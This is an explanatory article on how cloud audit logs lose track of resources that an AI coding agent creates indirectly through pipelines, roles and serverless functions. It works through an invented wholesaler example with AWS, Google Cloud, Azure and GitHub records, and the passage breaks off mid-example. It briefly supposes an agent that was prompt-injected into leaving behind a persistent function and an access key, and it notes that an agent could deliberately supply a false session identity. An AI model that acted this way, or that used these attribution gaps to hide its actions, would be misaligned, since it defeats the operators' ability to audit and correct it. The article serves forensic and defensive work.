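# Tracing cloud resources that an AI agent creates indirectly

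## How can an AI agent create a cloud resource that no log attributes to it?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Many agents now work on cloud infrastructure, meaning the servers, storage, databases and accounts that companies rent from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. The providers keep audit logs, which record who called which operation, when, and on what. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* says their purpose is to answer the question "Who did what, where, and when?"

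A cloud log attributes each request to a principal, the identity under which the request reaches the platform. A principal can be a person's user account, an identity that only software uses, or one of the provider's own services. If an agent has its own identity and makes a request itself, the log identifies it well enough. But if the agent's work causes another system to make the request, the log records that system's name, even though the new server or storage exists because of the agent.

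### An invented example

In this invented example, a wholesaler keeps its code on GitHub and runs its systems on AWS. Ruth, a developer there, asks a coding agent to export each day's orders for the firm's outside accountants. Her request starts agent session S-417. An agent session is one continuous run of the agent on one task. The agent has its own GitHub account, `coding-agent`, but no access to AWS.

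Session S-417 writes a short program and a configuration file, then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the company's code. Ruth's colleague Owen reads, approves and merges it. The example includes Owen because the approval of the person who asked for the work does not count in a repository that requires approvals, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, which covers GitHub's own coding agent.

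The merge starts a run of a pipeline, an automated process that builds and deploys code after a change. This pipeline reads the configuration file that S-417 wrote. The file is an example of infrastructure as code, which describes the wanted resources so that a tool can create any that are missing.

The run gets the permissions it needs to create anything on AWS by assuming a role, in this case `deploy-prod`. AWS's *IAM roles* defines a role as an identity with its own permissions but no password or permanent keys, "intended to be assumable by anyone who needs it". Whoever assumes the role receives temporary credentials, which are keys that expire after a set time, and gives up their own permissions while using it. On Google Cloud, the pipeline would more likely use a service account, which belongs to a piece of software instead of a person, but the effect on the log is much the same.

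According to a GitHub setup guide, GitHub issues the run a short-lived token, and AWS compares the token with a trust policy, the rule that sets who may assume the role. The guide's sample policies check the repository together with a branch or a deployment environment, though one accepts any branch in the repository. None checks for a person or an agent, so AWS can grant the role once the token shows that the run came from the main branch of the `orders` repository.

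The run creates a serverless function, `nightly-export`, which is code that the provider runs on request, on machines the customer doesn't manage. It also creates a schedule that starts the function at two in the morning, hours after session S-417 has ended. When the function starts, AWS's serverless service, Lambda, takes the role `export-role` on its behalf. AWS's *Defining Lambda function permissions with an execution role* describes this as automatic. The code then creates a storage bucket (a container for files). It also creates an access key (a long-lived credential) for `ledger-reader`, the user account that the accountants' software signs in with.

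| Step | Log | Principal on record | Does the agent's name appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-417 opens the pull request | GitHub | `coding-agent`, with Ruth as co-author | Yes |
| Owen merges it | GitHub | Owen | Only as author of the pull request |
| The pipeline run takes a role | AWS | The repository and branch in GitHub's token | No |
| The run creates the function and the schedule | AWS | `deploy-prod` | No |
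| Lambda takes the function's role at night | AWS | The Lambda service | No |
| The function creates the bucket | AWS | `export-role`, session `nightly-export` | No |
| The function creates the access key | AWS | `export-role`, session `nightly-export` | No |

The co-author in the top row follows GitHub's practice with Copilot. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* notes that every commit (a saved set of code changes) also carries the name of the developer who assigned the task. The lower rows are based on AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, which explains how AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, fills in the principal. A request made with a role's temporary credentials appears under the role and a session name. *AWS IAM Sensitive Operations via Lambda Execution Role* (2026), a detection rule from the security company Elastic for functions that create keys,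 users or roles, describes almost exactly the case in the last row. It says to look for the function's name in the session part of the identity.

Every entry in the table is accurate, and `export-role` did create the bucket. But the agent's name is in GitHub's records, the bucket's name is in AWS's records, and no single entry contains both.

### Direct and indirect creation

An agent creates a resource directly when its own session sends the create request, and indirectly when something it does causes another principal to send the request. A hand-off is the point where one system prompts a second system, which then acts under its own identity.

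The agent created all four resources in the example indirectly, but some are more indirect than others. S-417 described the function and the schedule in the configuration file, so anyone who reads the pull request will find them there. The bucket and the key are not in any configuration file. The function's code created them when it ran, and depending on how the agent wrote that code, it may create another pair every night.

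Even when an agent creates a resource directly, the log may not identify the agent. Many agents borrow a person's credentials, and *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that the agent's actions then look the same as that person's in every downstream log. Some platforms do this on purpose. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) presents a system for scientific computing in which each agent runs under the user's own account and token, so a job that the agent submits enters the audit trail as the user's job. This ensures that the agent can never do more than its user could, but it also means that nobody can later tell the two apart by looking at the principal.

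An agent's name can be missing from the logs in two ways: the agent uses a borrowed identity, so its name never appears, or its name is lost later in a hand-off. The wholesaler's agent has its own GitHub account, so only the hand-offs can explain why its name disappears.

### What can happen to the agent's identity at a step

At each step in a chain like this one, the identity in the previous record meets one of three fates.

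It can be *continued*, meaning that the next request goes out under the same principal. The pipeline run uses one session of `deploy-prod` to create the function and then the schedule, and both log entries show that session. Continuation would help trace an agent that had its own cloud identity. Google Cloud now offers one, introduced in *What's new in IAM* as a type of principal for agents that is distinct from both people and ordinary service accounts. If S-417 had held such an identity and created the bucket itself, the entry for the bucket would have shown the agent.

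The earlier identity can be *paired* with a new one, which means that a new principal makes the request and the record keeps both identities. For example, GitHub shows Owen's name on the pull request he merged, which still lists `coding-agent` as its author. The cloud providers have begun to pair identities too, mostly to distinguish an agent from its user. According to AWS's documentation for one of its own agents, the agent's calls to other services appear under the agent's role session, which includes the user's identifier. Google Cloud likewise records both the agent and the user who delegated the work. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a general version of this remedy, in which the credential itself contains separate identifiers for the person who authorized an action and the agent that performs it, so that any system that checks the credential can log both.

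How much a pairing helps depends on what the added value identifies. AWS hosts servers that let agents use its services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to a post on the AWS security blog, these servers forward a request with the user's existing credentials and add two markers, one showing that the request came through such a server and the other giving the server's name. A company can use the markers to prevent agents from deleting files, for example, while letting developers do so. The markers distinguish AI-driven requests from a developer's own, but they do not identify the agent session, so a company with forty sessions running that afternoon would still have to work out which one made the request.

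Finally, the identity can be *replaced*. A new principal makes the request, and the record of that request contains nothing about the earlier principal. This happens twice in the example, when the pipeline run assumes `deploy-prod` and when Lambda assumes `export-role`. The steps between and after these are continued, but they carry forward the replacement identity. After a single replaced step, the records of all later steps omit the agent, and they can be traced to it only if some other record links the new principal to the earlier one.

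The loss of the author's name through replacement is a side effect of good security practices, not an oversight. A pipeline has its own role so that the people and agents who write code need no standing permission to change production systems. The token exchange in GitHub's guide also means the company doesn't have to store long-lived AWS keys on GitHub, where someone might steal them.

### Why the missing name matters

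Suppose the wholesaler discovers the next morning that S-417 had followed malicious instructions hidden in a document it read. To shut the agent out, the company suspends `coding-agent`, which stops it from opening new pull requests. But the agent never had access to AWS, so the suspension changes nothing there. The bucket still exists, the key still works, and the schedule starts the function again at two in the morning.

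Revoking the roles' credentials has a limited effect. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a control that attaches a blanket denial to a role. The denial covers everyone who assumed the role before the administrator used the control, or within about 30 seconds afterwards, but not anyone who assumes it later. Using the control on `export-role` would stop a function in the middle of its work, but Lambda would get new credentials the following night. The control would not affect the access key, which belongs to a different principal, `ledger-reader`. Whoever holds the key can do anything that `ledger-reader` may do.

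The company therefore has to find each resource and deal with it individually. AWS's *What can I do if I notice unauthorized activity* treats this as separate from replacing exposed keys. It tells customers to check, in every region, that they launched all the resources in the account. This check is sensible for finding an intruder's servers but weak here. Most people reviewing the list would overlook `nightly-export` because it came through the company's own pipeline after a colleague had approved it.

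Searching the log may not help them either. A troubleshooting guide from AWS describes the usual method, using an unexplained server as its example. The investigator looks up the server in CloudTrail, finds the access key and user name behind the launch, and then lists what else that key did in the past 90 days. The guide restricts the method to long-term credentials. With the bucket, the wholesaler would get only as far as a temporary key belonging to `export-role`. Starting from the agent is worse, because the agent has no AWS key to look up. A search of CloudTrail for `coding-agent` returns an empty list, and a hurried investigator could easily conclude that the agent created nothing.

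AWS can also tag resources with their creator, but the tag only repeats information from the log. According to AWS documentation, the `aws:createdBy` tag contains the user or role session that made the call, and AWS derives it from CloudTrail. An administrator has to switch the tag on beforehand, and it applies only to listed resource types, which include buckets but not Lambda functions, schedules or access keys. The wholesaler would therefore have one tag, on the bucket, identifying `export-role`.

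Elastic's detection rule would do somewhat better, at least for the key. It raises an alert when a function's role successfully creates an access key, and in the accompanying guide Elastic rightly advises investigators to work back from the session name to the function and to how the company deployed it. But the rule covers only operations on identities and permissions, so creating the bucket would raise no alert. Elastic also warns that some organizations have functions that create such keys deliberately.

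Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that such cases reflect a general weakness in existing records, which suit the failure of a single component but are too coarse to trace responsibility through a chain of agents, tools and platforms. This is a position paper about agentic AI in general, and it does not measure how often cloud logs fail to identify an agent.

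The nearest measurement concerns people rather than AI agents. In *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*, Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) built a system to find the people responsible for a cloud resource and tested it on 100 AWS resources in one organization. They note that the recorded creator is often a role session or a pipeline. Of the 198 owners that the system found and a separate check confirmed, audit-log activity supported 18%, work tickets 65%, and pull requests and commits 46%. For a general-purpose agent run as a comparison, the audit log's share was 29%. Some of the gap comes from the set-up, because the audit log reached back 90 days and the tickets and code history two years or more. Owners also aren't always creators, since the person who runs a database today may have had no part in setting it up. Even so, the figures suggest that the wholesaler should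 look for session S-417 in the pull request and the ticket behind it more than in the cloud's own log.

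## At which step does a cloud audit log stop naming the agent?

A cloud audit log usually stops naming the agent at the first request that a pipeline or cloud service makes under its own role. Before that step, several log fields can hold the agent's name or session number, but some stay empty unless the customer arranges to fill them.

In the wholesaler's case, the agent's name is already missing from the first entry in AWS's log, because the agent has no access to AWS and the pipeline makes the first request there. To see how far the log's fields could carry a name, suppose instead that the wholesaler had given the agent access through a role named `agent-role`, and that session S-417 worked on AWS directly.

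### The principal: `type`, `arn` and `sessionIssuer`

Each CloudTrail entry has a `userIdentity` block that describes the principal. AWS lists only one of the block's fields as required: `type`, which gives the kind of identity, such as a user account, a role session or an AWS service. The `arn` field holds the principal's Amazon Resource Name, a unique identifier that ends with the user or role that made the call.

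If S-417 used a long-term key that belonged to Ruth, the block, shortened, would look like this:

```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "IAMUser",
  "arn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:user/Ruth",
  "userName": "Ruth"
}
```

These fields would be identical if Ruth had typed the command herself. If S-417 used `agent-role` instead, the block would show a role session:

```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
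  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/agent-role/S-417",
  "sessionContext": {
    "sessionIssuer": { "type": "Role", "userName": "agent-role" }
  }
}
```

The `arn` now ends with the role and a session name, a label the caller supplies when assuming the role. In this version of the example, the session number appears there only because the wholesaler arranged for it. If a program supplied the same label every time, its entries would identify the role but not the agent session.

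For a role session, `sessionIssuer` describes the role that the temporary credentials came from, so it doesn't show who assumed the role. The log entry for the `AssumeRole` call does. That entry also includes the ID of the new temporary key, which later entries can repeat in the `accessKeyId` field, so an investigator can match them to the call. But AWS warns that `accessKeyId` may be missing or empty.

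When a caller assumes the role, the `type` in the log entry depends on the kind of caller. `AWSAccount` means another customer account, `AWSService` means an Amazon service, and `WebIdentityUser` means a caller with a token from an outside provider. The pipeline uses such a token to assume `deploy-prod`.

Many organizations don't give their agents an identity that would show up in these fields. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. Respondents were asked how an agent's identity typically appears when it acts, and could give more than one answer. 36% said the agent has a dedicated identity, 52% said it uses an application or workload identity, 43% said a shared service account, and 31% said a human user's identity.

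In the same survey, 32% said they could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. According to the report's summary, the other 68% "cannot clearly distinguish" the two. This overstates the result, since the 68% presumably includes people who can usually tell them apart, but not very clearly. 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator, though only 25% agreed strongly.

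These are people's opinions of their own organizations, and nobody tested whether the organizations could do the tracing. Baron also discloses that Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The questions were about agents' actions in general. If they had been about a bucket that a function created overnight, the 69% would probably have been lower.

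### Source identity

The session name lasts only as long as the role session. Suppose S-417 uses `agent-role` to assume a second role, `storage-admin`, and supplies the session name `tidy-up`. CloudTrail's entries for the second role then end in `storage-admin/tidy-up`, which doesn't contain the session number.

AWS has a separate field for this problem, `sourceIdentity`. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* describes it as a custom string that identifies the person or application behind a role session.

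An administrator first grants the `sts:SetSourceIdentity` permission to the caller and in the role's trust policy. If either grant is missing, AWS refuses any attempt to assume the role with a source identity. The program that launches the agent then assumes `agent-role` and passes `S-417` as the source identity. CloudTrail stores this value with the parameters of the `AssumeRole` call.

From then on, every request in the role session includes the value, and nobody can change it until the session ends. When S-417 uses the session to assume `storage-admin`, AWS carries the value over automatically. If the agent tried to supply a different one at this point, AWS would deny the request. The same holds if `storage-admin` is in another of the company's accounts, provided that the administrators of both accounts have granted the permission. An entry from the second role would look like this:

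```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/storage-admin/tidy-up",
  "sessionContext": {
    "sessionIssuer": { "type": "Role", "userName": "storage-admin" },
    "sourceIdentity": "S-417"
  }
}
```

The value must be 2 to 64 characters long. It can contain letters, digits, underscores and a few punctuation marks, but no slashes or colons, so it can't be a web address. The limit leaves room for one typical 36-character session identifier but not two, so a company can't record both a parent agent and a child agent unless it uses shorter identifiers.

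AWS doesn't control what the value is, and tells customers to control how users or sign-in systems provide it. If the agent itself assumes the first role, it can supply another session's number, by mistake or deliberately, and AWS will preserve the wrong number through every later role. The value is much better evidence if the program that launches the agent sets it and the agent receives only the resulting credentials.

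When a caller assumes a role with a token from an outside issuer, the source identity has to be inside the token. GitHub issues the token, so the wholesaler's pipeline can't add `S-417` itself when it assumes `deploy-prod`.

According to the same page, CloudTrail doesn't capture the source identity when an AWS service or a service-linked role acts on behalf of a federated or workforce identity. A service-linked role belongs to a particular AWS service, a federated identity comes from an outside sign-in system, and a workforce identity belongs to a company employee. So if someone signs in through the company's directory and asks a service to do something, the source identity field can be empty in the log entries for the service's work.

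The nightly function in the example is a simpler case. Lambda assumes `export-role` by itself at two in the morning. S-417 isn't using one role to assume another, so AWS has no earlier source identity to carry over. Source identity carries through only the roles that the agent assumes itself, so it is missing from work that the agent leaves for a service to do.

Two other fields add a second identity to an entry. `onBehalfOf` holds the ID of a user in IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for employees. AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* describes role sessions in which CloudTrail logs this ID with every action of the role. The newer `invokedByDelegate` holds the account number of an outside product provider that has temporary access to the customer's account. If the wholesaler bought its agent from a vendor with this kind of access, the log would identify the vendor. Even with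 these fields, the wholesaler would still need to get the session number from somewhere else.

### When an AWS service makes the request

Handing work to an AWS service doesn't always remove the agent's name from the log. Often the service reuses the caller's authority through a mechanism that AWS calls forward access sessions. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) gives the example of a role named `data-reader` that requests an encrypted file from S3, the storage service. S3 checks whether the role may read the file, but can't decrypt it alone, so it sends a request to the key management service, KMS, on behalf of `data-reader`. KMS then checks whether `data-reader` may use the key, even though the role never contacted KMS itself.

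In CloudTrail, such a request keeps the caller's `arn` and gains a field named `invokedBy`, which contains the name of the service that sent it. If S-417 asked CloudFormation to create a bucket, the entry for the bucket could look like this:

```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/agent-role/S-417",
  "invokedBy": "cloudformation.amazonaws.com"
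}
```

In CloudFormation, AWS's tool for infrastructure as code, an optional role determines whether the log entry for a new resource names the agent. AWS's *Forward access sessions (FAS) requests and permission evaluation* explains that a user can give CloudFormation a role when creating resources, but doesn't have to. Without one, the caller must have permission for everything that CloudFormation creates, and an investigator who looks up the bucket finds `agent-role` and S-417. With one, CloudFormation assumes that role and works under it, so the investigator finds that role instead and has to look for the earlier request in which somebody supplied it.

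A request can also pass through several services. In AWS's example, a user calls CloudFormation, which calls the database service DynamoDB, which calls KMS. AWS lists these services in order in `aws:CalledVia`, a condition key, which is a value that access policies can test when AWS decides whether to allow a request. For example, a company can allow use of an encryption key only for requests that came through DynamoDB. The log's `invokedBy` field holds only one service name, so it shows less of the route than `aws:CalledVia`.

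Forwarded requests may lose the source identity, even though they keep the `arn`. AWS says that forward access sessions pass on the caller's session attributes, but the documented limit on source identity also covers services that act for federated and workforce users. A careful company would put the session number in both the session name and the source identity. The session name then identifies the agent in forwarded requests, and the source identity identifies it after a role change.

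A service that runs the customer's code works differently. Lambda doesn't run `nightly-export` with the authority of whoever created the function. It takes `export-role`, and CloudTrail records that step roughly like this:

```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AWSService",
  "invokedBy": "lambda.amazonaws.com"
}
```

The function then creates the bucket under the new role:

```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
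  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/export-role/nightly-export",
  "sessionContext": {
    "sessionIssuer": { "type": "Role", "userName": "export-role" }
  }
}
```

Neither block contains anything about the agent, and neither would even if S-417 had created the function itself with a valid source identity. CloudTrail would have recorded S-417 in the entry for the function's creation. But a service forwards a caller's authority only to complete the caller's own request, and the request to create a function is complete once the function exists, so it doesn't cover what the code does at two in the morning. `aws:CalledVia` doesn't help either, because AWS omits it whenever a service uses a service role or a service-linked role.

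AWS fills in the `invokedBy` field when a service forwards a request, but also when a service makes a request under its own identity or a role that it uses, so the field alone doesn't show whose authority the service was using. An investigator can tell from the `arn`. If it contains the agent's role session, the agent's request led to this one. If it contains a role that the service assumed, the investigator has to continue the trace elsewhere, for instance in the `inScopeOf` field, which can identify the function.

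### Requests through AWS's MCP servers

The servers that connect agents to AWS through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also use forward access sessions. The most general of them, the AWS MCP Server, left preview on 6 May 2026. An agent can use it to call any AWS operation through a single tool, according to AWS (2026), so a large share of what agents create directly on AWS could eventually pass through it.

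The two markers these servers add to a request are condition keys. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is either true or false, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` holds a server name, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` for the general server or `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com` for the one that manages container clusters. AWS adds both keys on its own side, so a caller can't forge them.

In CloudTrail, the server's name appears in `invokedBy`, next to the `arn` of whoever's credentials the agent was using:

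```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/developer/ruth",
  "invokedBy": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com"
},
"sourceIPAddress": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com"
```

The server's name also fills `sourceIPAddress`, where an investigator would normally look for the network address of the requesting machine. The company may not have the entry at all, because AWS classifies these calls as data events, which a customer has to switch on before CloudTrail delivers them to the customer's stored log. Work that happens later under another role does not carry the mark.

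The server's own entries can narrow the search to a session. AWS documents a `CallTool` entry that contains the parameters the agent sent and an MCP session ID. If the wholesaler's agent software also keeps that ID, the company can tell which of forty sessions made the call. In AWS's published samples, the ID is in the `CallTool` entry but not in the entry for the resulting operation, so the investigator would have to match the two by principal, time and content. If an agent signs in through OAuth, a common method of granting software access to an account, its requests include the identifier of the sign-in session, which can be used to find when a user authorized the agent's software.

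A company that runs an MCP server itself gets none of this automatically. AWS recommends that the server's code assume a role and attach session tags, which are labels on a role session. In its sample, one tag marks the session as AI and another names the server. The tags appear in the log entry that records the server assuming the role, and the session name links that entry to the later ones. The company could also add a tag for the agent session, but relying on any of these tags means trusting the server code that writes them.

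### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud's audit log records the principal in `principalEmail`. The log has two other fields for requests that originated with someone else, each covering a different kind of step.

The first, `serviceAccountDelegationInfo`, is for impersonation, in which a principal obtains short-lived credentials for a service account and then acts as that account. In Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts*, a user impersonates a service account to create a messaging topic, and the entry for the topic contains both identities. An agent with its own account would appear in the same way:

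```
"authenticationInfo": {
  "principalEmail": "deploy@wholesale-orders.iam.gserviceaccount.com",
  "serviceAccountDelegationInfo": [
    { "firstPartyPrincipal": {
        "principalEmail": "coding-agent@wholesale-orders.iam.gserviceaccount.com" } }
  ]
}
```

This is a clear advantage over AWS, where the equivalent entry would show only the role unless the company had set up source identity. Google takes the identity from the credentials, so the company doesn't have to invent a value or trust a program to supply the right one. If several principals impersonated one another in turn, Google Cloud's *AuditLog* guarantees that the list keeps the original order. The field can also hold identities from outside Google, such as a pipeline on another platform, but it would then show the pipeline and not the agent whose code the pipeline was running.

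The second field, `serviceDelegationHistory`, covers a service that uses its own account to do something for a user. It can hold the original principal, the services involved and details of the job. In Google's example, a user creates a data job and one of Google's service agents carries it out. (A service agent is an account through which a Google service acts, not an AI agent.) In such a case, AWS's `invokedBy` identifies only the service, while Google's field can also identify who asked for the work. Only some service agents fill it in, so an empty field doesn't show that the service acted without a user's request.

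Code that runs on a virtual machine raises the same difficulty as the function on AWS. The person or agent who creates the machine can attach a service account to it, and any program on the machine then uses that account automatically. The log entry for the machine itself records both the creator and the attached account. An investigator who starts from a bucket that the program made would have to trace the account to the machine, and then the machine to its creator. This is harder if the company attaches one account to many machines.

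Google's log format also now includes an object named `callerAgent`, for information about a caller that is an agent, but Google Cloud hasn't defined any fields for it yet. Until it does, an investigator can use `callerSuppliedUserAgent`, the text in which a program describes itself, but only as a hint, because Google warns that nobody authenticates this text.

Azure's activity log records the user or application that made a request in its `caller` field, along with claims from the token that the caller presented. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, now has identities specifically for agents, so an agent can be the caller. But when an agent triggers a pipeline that signs in as a different application, the pipeline presents its own token, and the claims in the log entry describe the pipeline.

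The table shows which fields still lead to the agent after each kind of step, assuming the agent had its own identity beforehand.

| Kind of step | Surviving field | Lost field |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: the agent's role session assumes a second role | `sourceIdentity`, if the company set it | The first role and session name in `arn` |
| AWS: a service forwards the agent's authority | `arn`, with the service added in `invokedBy` | Possibly `sourceIdentity` |
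| AWS: a managed MCP server forwards the request | `arn`, with the server added in `invokedBy` | The machine's address in `sourceIPAddress` |
| AWS: CloudFormation works under a role that the caller supplied | None in the new resource's entry | The agent's `arn` |
| AWS: a function runs under its own role | None in the new resource's entry | The agent's `arn` and `sourceIdentity` |
| Google Cloud: the agent impersonates a service account | `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` | The agent's address in `principalEmail` |
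| Google Cloud: a service agent carries out a job | `serviceDelegationHistory`, for some services | The agent's address in `principalEmail` |
| Google Cloud: code runs under a machine's attached account | None that is certain to identify the creator | The creator's address in `principalEmail` |
| Azure: a pipeline signs in as another application | None in `caller` or the claims | The agent's identity in `caller` |

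## How is a pipeline's work traced to the agent's commit?

An investigator can trace a pipeline's work by matching the cloud login to a pipeline run, the run to a commit, and the commit to a pull request and an agent session. GitHub records most of these links well, but the link between the login and the run is weak. When the pipeline signs in, GitHub gives AWS the run's number, which AWS's log leaves out unless the company puts it in the session name.

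The links are easier to follow forwards, from session S-417 to the cloud. From here on, we assume that the wholesaler's `coding-agent` leaves the same records as GitHub's Copilot.

### From the session to the commit

Copilot's commits, which name the agent as author and the person who gave it the task as co-author, have also contained a link to the log of the agent session since March 2026. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* describes the link as permanent. It is in a trailer, a labelled line at the end of the commit message:

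```
Add nightly export of orders

Co-authored-by: Ruth
Agent-Logs-Url: (address of the log of session S-417)
```

The session log shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, users can archive the cloud agent's sessions but can't delete them, so the log should still be there months later. Copilot's commits are also digitally signed. Git, the version-control software that GitHub is built on, lets anyone put any author's name and any trailer in a commit, so neither proves who made the commit without a valid signature.

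The co-author line identifies only the person who started the task, even though other people can send the agent instructions while it works. If Owen had told S-417 halfway through to create an access key, the commit would still list only Ruth as co-author.

GitHub's audit log holds a separate record of the link between the agent's actions and its session. Going by the fields in GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, the entry for S-417's pull request would look roughly like this:

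```
"action": "pull_request.create",
"actor": "coding-agent",
"actor_is_agent": true,
"agent_session_id": "S-417",
"user": "ruth"
```

`actor_is_agent` is true in every entry for an agent's action, and `user` is the person who initiated the action. `agent_session_id` appears only if the event resulted from an agent session, so an entry can show that an agent acted without showing which session. Owen's merge is a person's action, so its entry has no `agent_session_id` either.

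Only the owners of a GitHub enterprise account can view these entries, and they can see only the last 180 days. The trailer lasts as long as the commit, so it may be the only record left when a company investigates an old bucket.

An agent that uses a person's token leaves far less evidence. Suppose Ruth runs a coding agent on her laptop, and it pushes (uploads) its commits with her GitHub token. GitHub records Ruth as the pusher. The author's name comes from the laptop's Git settings and is normally hers too. GitHub receives an ordinary request from Ruth, and nothing in it prompts GitHub to fill in the agent fields. Some coding tools add a trailer with their own name to the commit message, but a user can remove it. The session log may exist only on the laptop. Even Copilot's local sessions are private by default, and users can delete them.

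A deploy key, which gives access to one repository and doesn't belong to a person, can be even more misleading because the pipeline run may name someone who doesn't know about the agent. If an agent pushes with a deploy key, the run shows the administrator who verified the key as the pusher, according to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*.

### From the commit to the merge

When Owen merges the pull request, the commit that reaches the main branch may not be the one S-417 made. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a long number computed from the commit's contents, so any change to a commit gives it a new hash.

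An ordinary merge leaves the agent's commits unchanged, including their hashes, trailers and signatures, and adds a merge commit. A squash merge combines them into a single new commit. Whether the trailer is kept depends on the repository's settings and on Owen, who can edit the message before he merges. Even if it is kept, it may end up in the middle of a longer message, where a tool that reads only the last lines will miss it. A rebase merge copies each commit with its message, including any trailer, but the copies have new hashes and the original signatures don't apply to them.

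The safest way back is through the pull request, which stays on GitHub and still lists the original commits. GitHub can look up the pull request that brought a commit into the main branch. If the trailer is gone, a preview command that GitHub documents can find the session from the pull request's number:

```
gh agent-task view --repo wholesaler/orders 57 --log
```

GitHub also records Owen's approval in the pull request as a review, with his account, the time and the commit he reviewed. The merge is a separate event, and someone else may carry it out. Some companies also require a person to approve the deployment. If a pipeline run opened the pull request with the token that GitHub gives every run, GitHub holds back the resulting test runs until someone with write access approves them. An investigator may therefore find several approvals of one change, by different people.

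An approval is good evidence that someone using Owen's account accepted a particular version of the change. It may not cover commits the agent pushed later, so the investigator should compare the commit in the review with the last one before the merge. The approval is poor evidence of who started the change, because a required approval must come from someone other than the person who asked for the work. The pull request's author and the session behind it show where the change came from, even if approving it made Owen partly responsible.

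### From the merge to the pipeline run

The merge pushes new commits to the main branch, and the push starts the pipeline run. GitHub gives the run an ID and records a commit hash and two accounts. GitHub's *Available contexts* defines `actor` as the user who triggered the initial run and `triggering_actor` as the user who initiated the current one. In the wholesaler's case both are Owen, because these fields identify who pushed the change, regardless of who wrote it. An investigator who looked only at these fields would attribute the agent's work to Owen.

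SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, warns that this gap is a security problem. Some pipelines grant special permissions if `actor` is a trusted account. An attacker can pass that check by getting a trusted bot to make a change that starts the run.

The two accounts can differ after a re-run. Suppose the deployment fails and Ruth restarts it on Thursday. `actor` is still Owen, but `triggering_actor` is now Ruth. The run ID and the commit stay the same, while `run_attempt` goes from 1 to 2. Under a rule introduced in GitHub's *Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor*, the restarted run has Owen's privileges, not Ruth's. An agent that restarts someone else's run appears only in `triggering_actor`. The investigator therefore needs the attempt number as well as the run ID, especially if AWS's log shows that the function appeared days after the merge.

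The commit hash leads back to the agent more reliably than either account does, but its meaning depends on what started the run.

| What started the run | Commit on the run's record |
|---|---|
| A push, including a merge | The last commit in the push |
| Someone opening or updating a pull request | A test merge of the pull request into its target branch |
| Another run starting or finishing | The latest commit on the default branch |
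| A call from another workflow (a pipeline's definition file) | The same commit as the calling workflow |
| A request from a system outside GitHub | The latest commit on the default branch |

After an ordinary merge, the last commit in the push is the merge commit, so the investigator won't find the hash of S-417's own commit on the run and has to list the commits that the merge brought in. The test merge is harder to recognise because it is a temporary commit on neither the agent's branch nor the main branch. GitHub keeps the hash of the pull request's latest real commit in a separate field, `github.event.pull_request.head.sha`.

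A run started by another run can record the wrong person's commit. Many companies test code in one workflow and deploy it in another, which starts when the tests finish. The deployment run records the latest commit on the default branch, as a scheduled run does. If another developer merged something while S-417's tests were running, the deployment run records that developer's commit. The deployment run's event data includes the test run's ID, so the investigator can look up the test run and read the commit there. GitHub allows at most three further runs to follow the first in this way.

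A run can also request another run directly. Most events that a run causes with its GitHub token don't start new runs, which prevents endless loops, but direct requests do. The requesting run can send data with the request, but if that data doesn't include its own run ID, the investigator may have little besides the timing to connect the two runs.

GitHub's cloud agent works inside a pipeline run, which ends if someone stops the session. The repository's list of runs can therefore include both the run in which S-417 wrote the code and the run that deployed it, but only the second signed in to AWS.

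### From the run to the cloud login

The deployment run signs in through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one system accept another system's signed statement of identity. The exchange works as follows:

1. The workflow file gives the job permission to request an identity token, through the setting `id-token: write`.
2. The job requests the token, using an address and a temporary password that GitHub has placed on the machine.
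3. GitHub returns a signed token containing claims, which are named facts about the run.
4. The job sends the token to AWS in an `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity` request, together with the role it wants and a session name.
5. AWS checks the signature and compares the claims with the role's trust policy. If they match, it returns temporary credentials.
6. The job uses the credentials to create the function and the schedule.

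The claims in GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* would easily identify the run, since they include the repository, branch, run ID, attempt and `actor`. Published sample tokens also contain the commit hash in a `sha` claim, which the reference doesn't list. There is no claim for `triggering_actor`, so the token doesn't separately identify whoever restarted a run.

Very little of this reaches AWS's log. Steele, in *AWS federation comes to GitHub Actions*, published a sample token and a CloudTrail entry from the same repository in 2021, before GitHub had announced the feature. Comparing the two gives this result:

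| Claim | Contents | In the CloudTrail entry? |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | The repository and the branch | Yes |
| `aud` (audience) | The intended recipient of the token | Yes |
| `run_id`, `run_attempt` | The run and the attempt | No |
| `sha` | The commit | No |
| `actor` | The account that started the run | No |

A 2024 sample entry from AWS has no fields for the run or the commit either. The wholesaler's login entry would look roughly like this:

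```
"eventName": "AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "WebIdentityUser",
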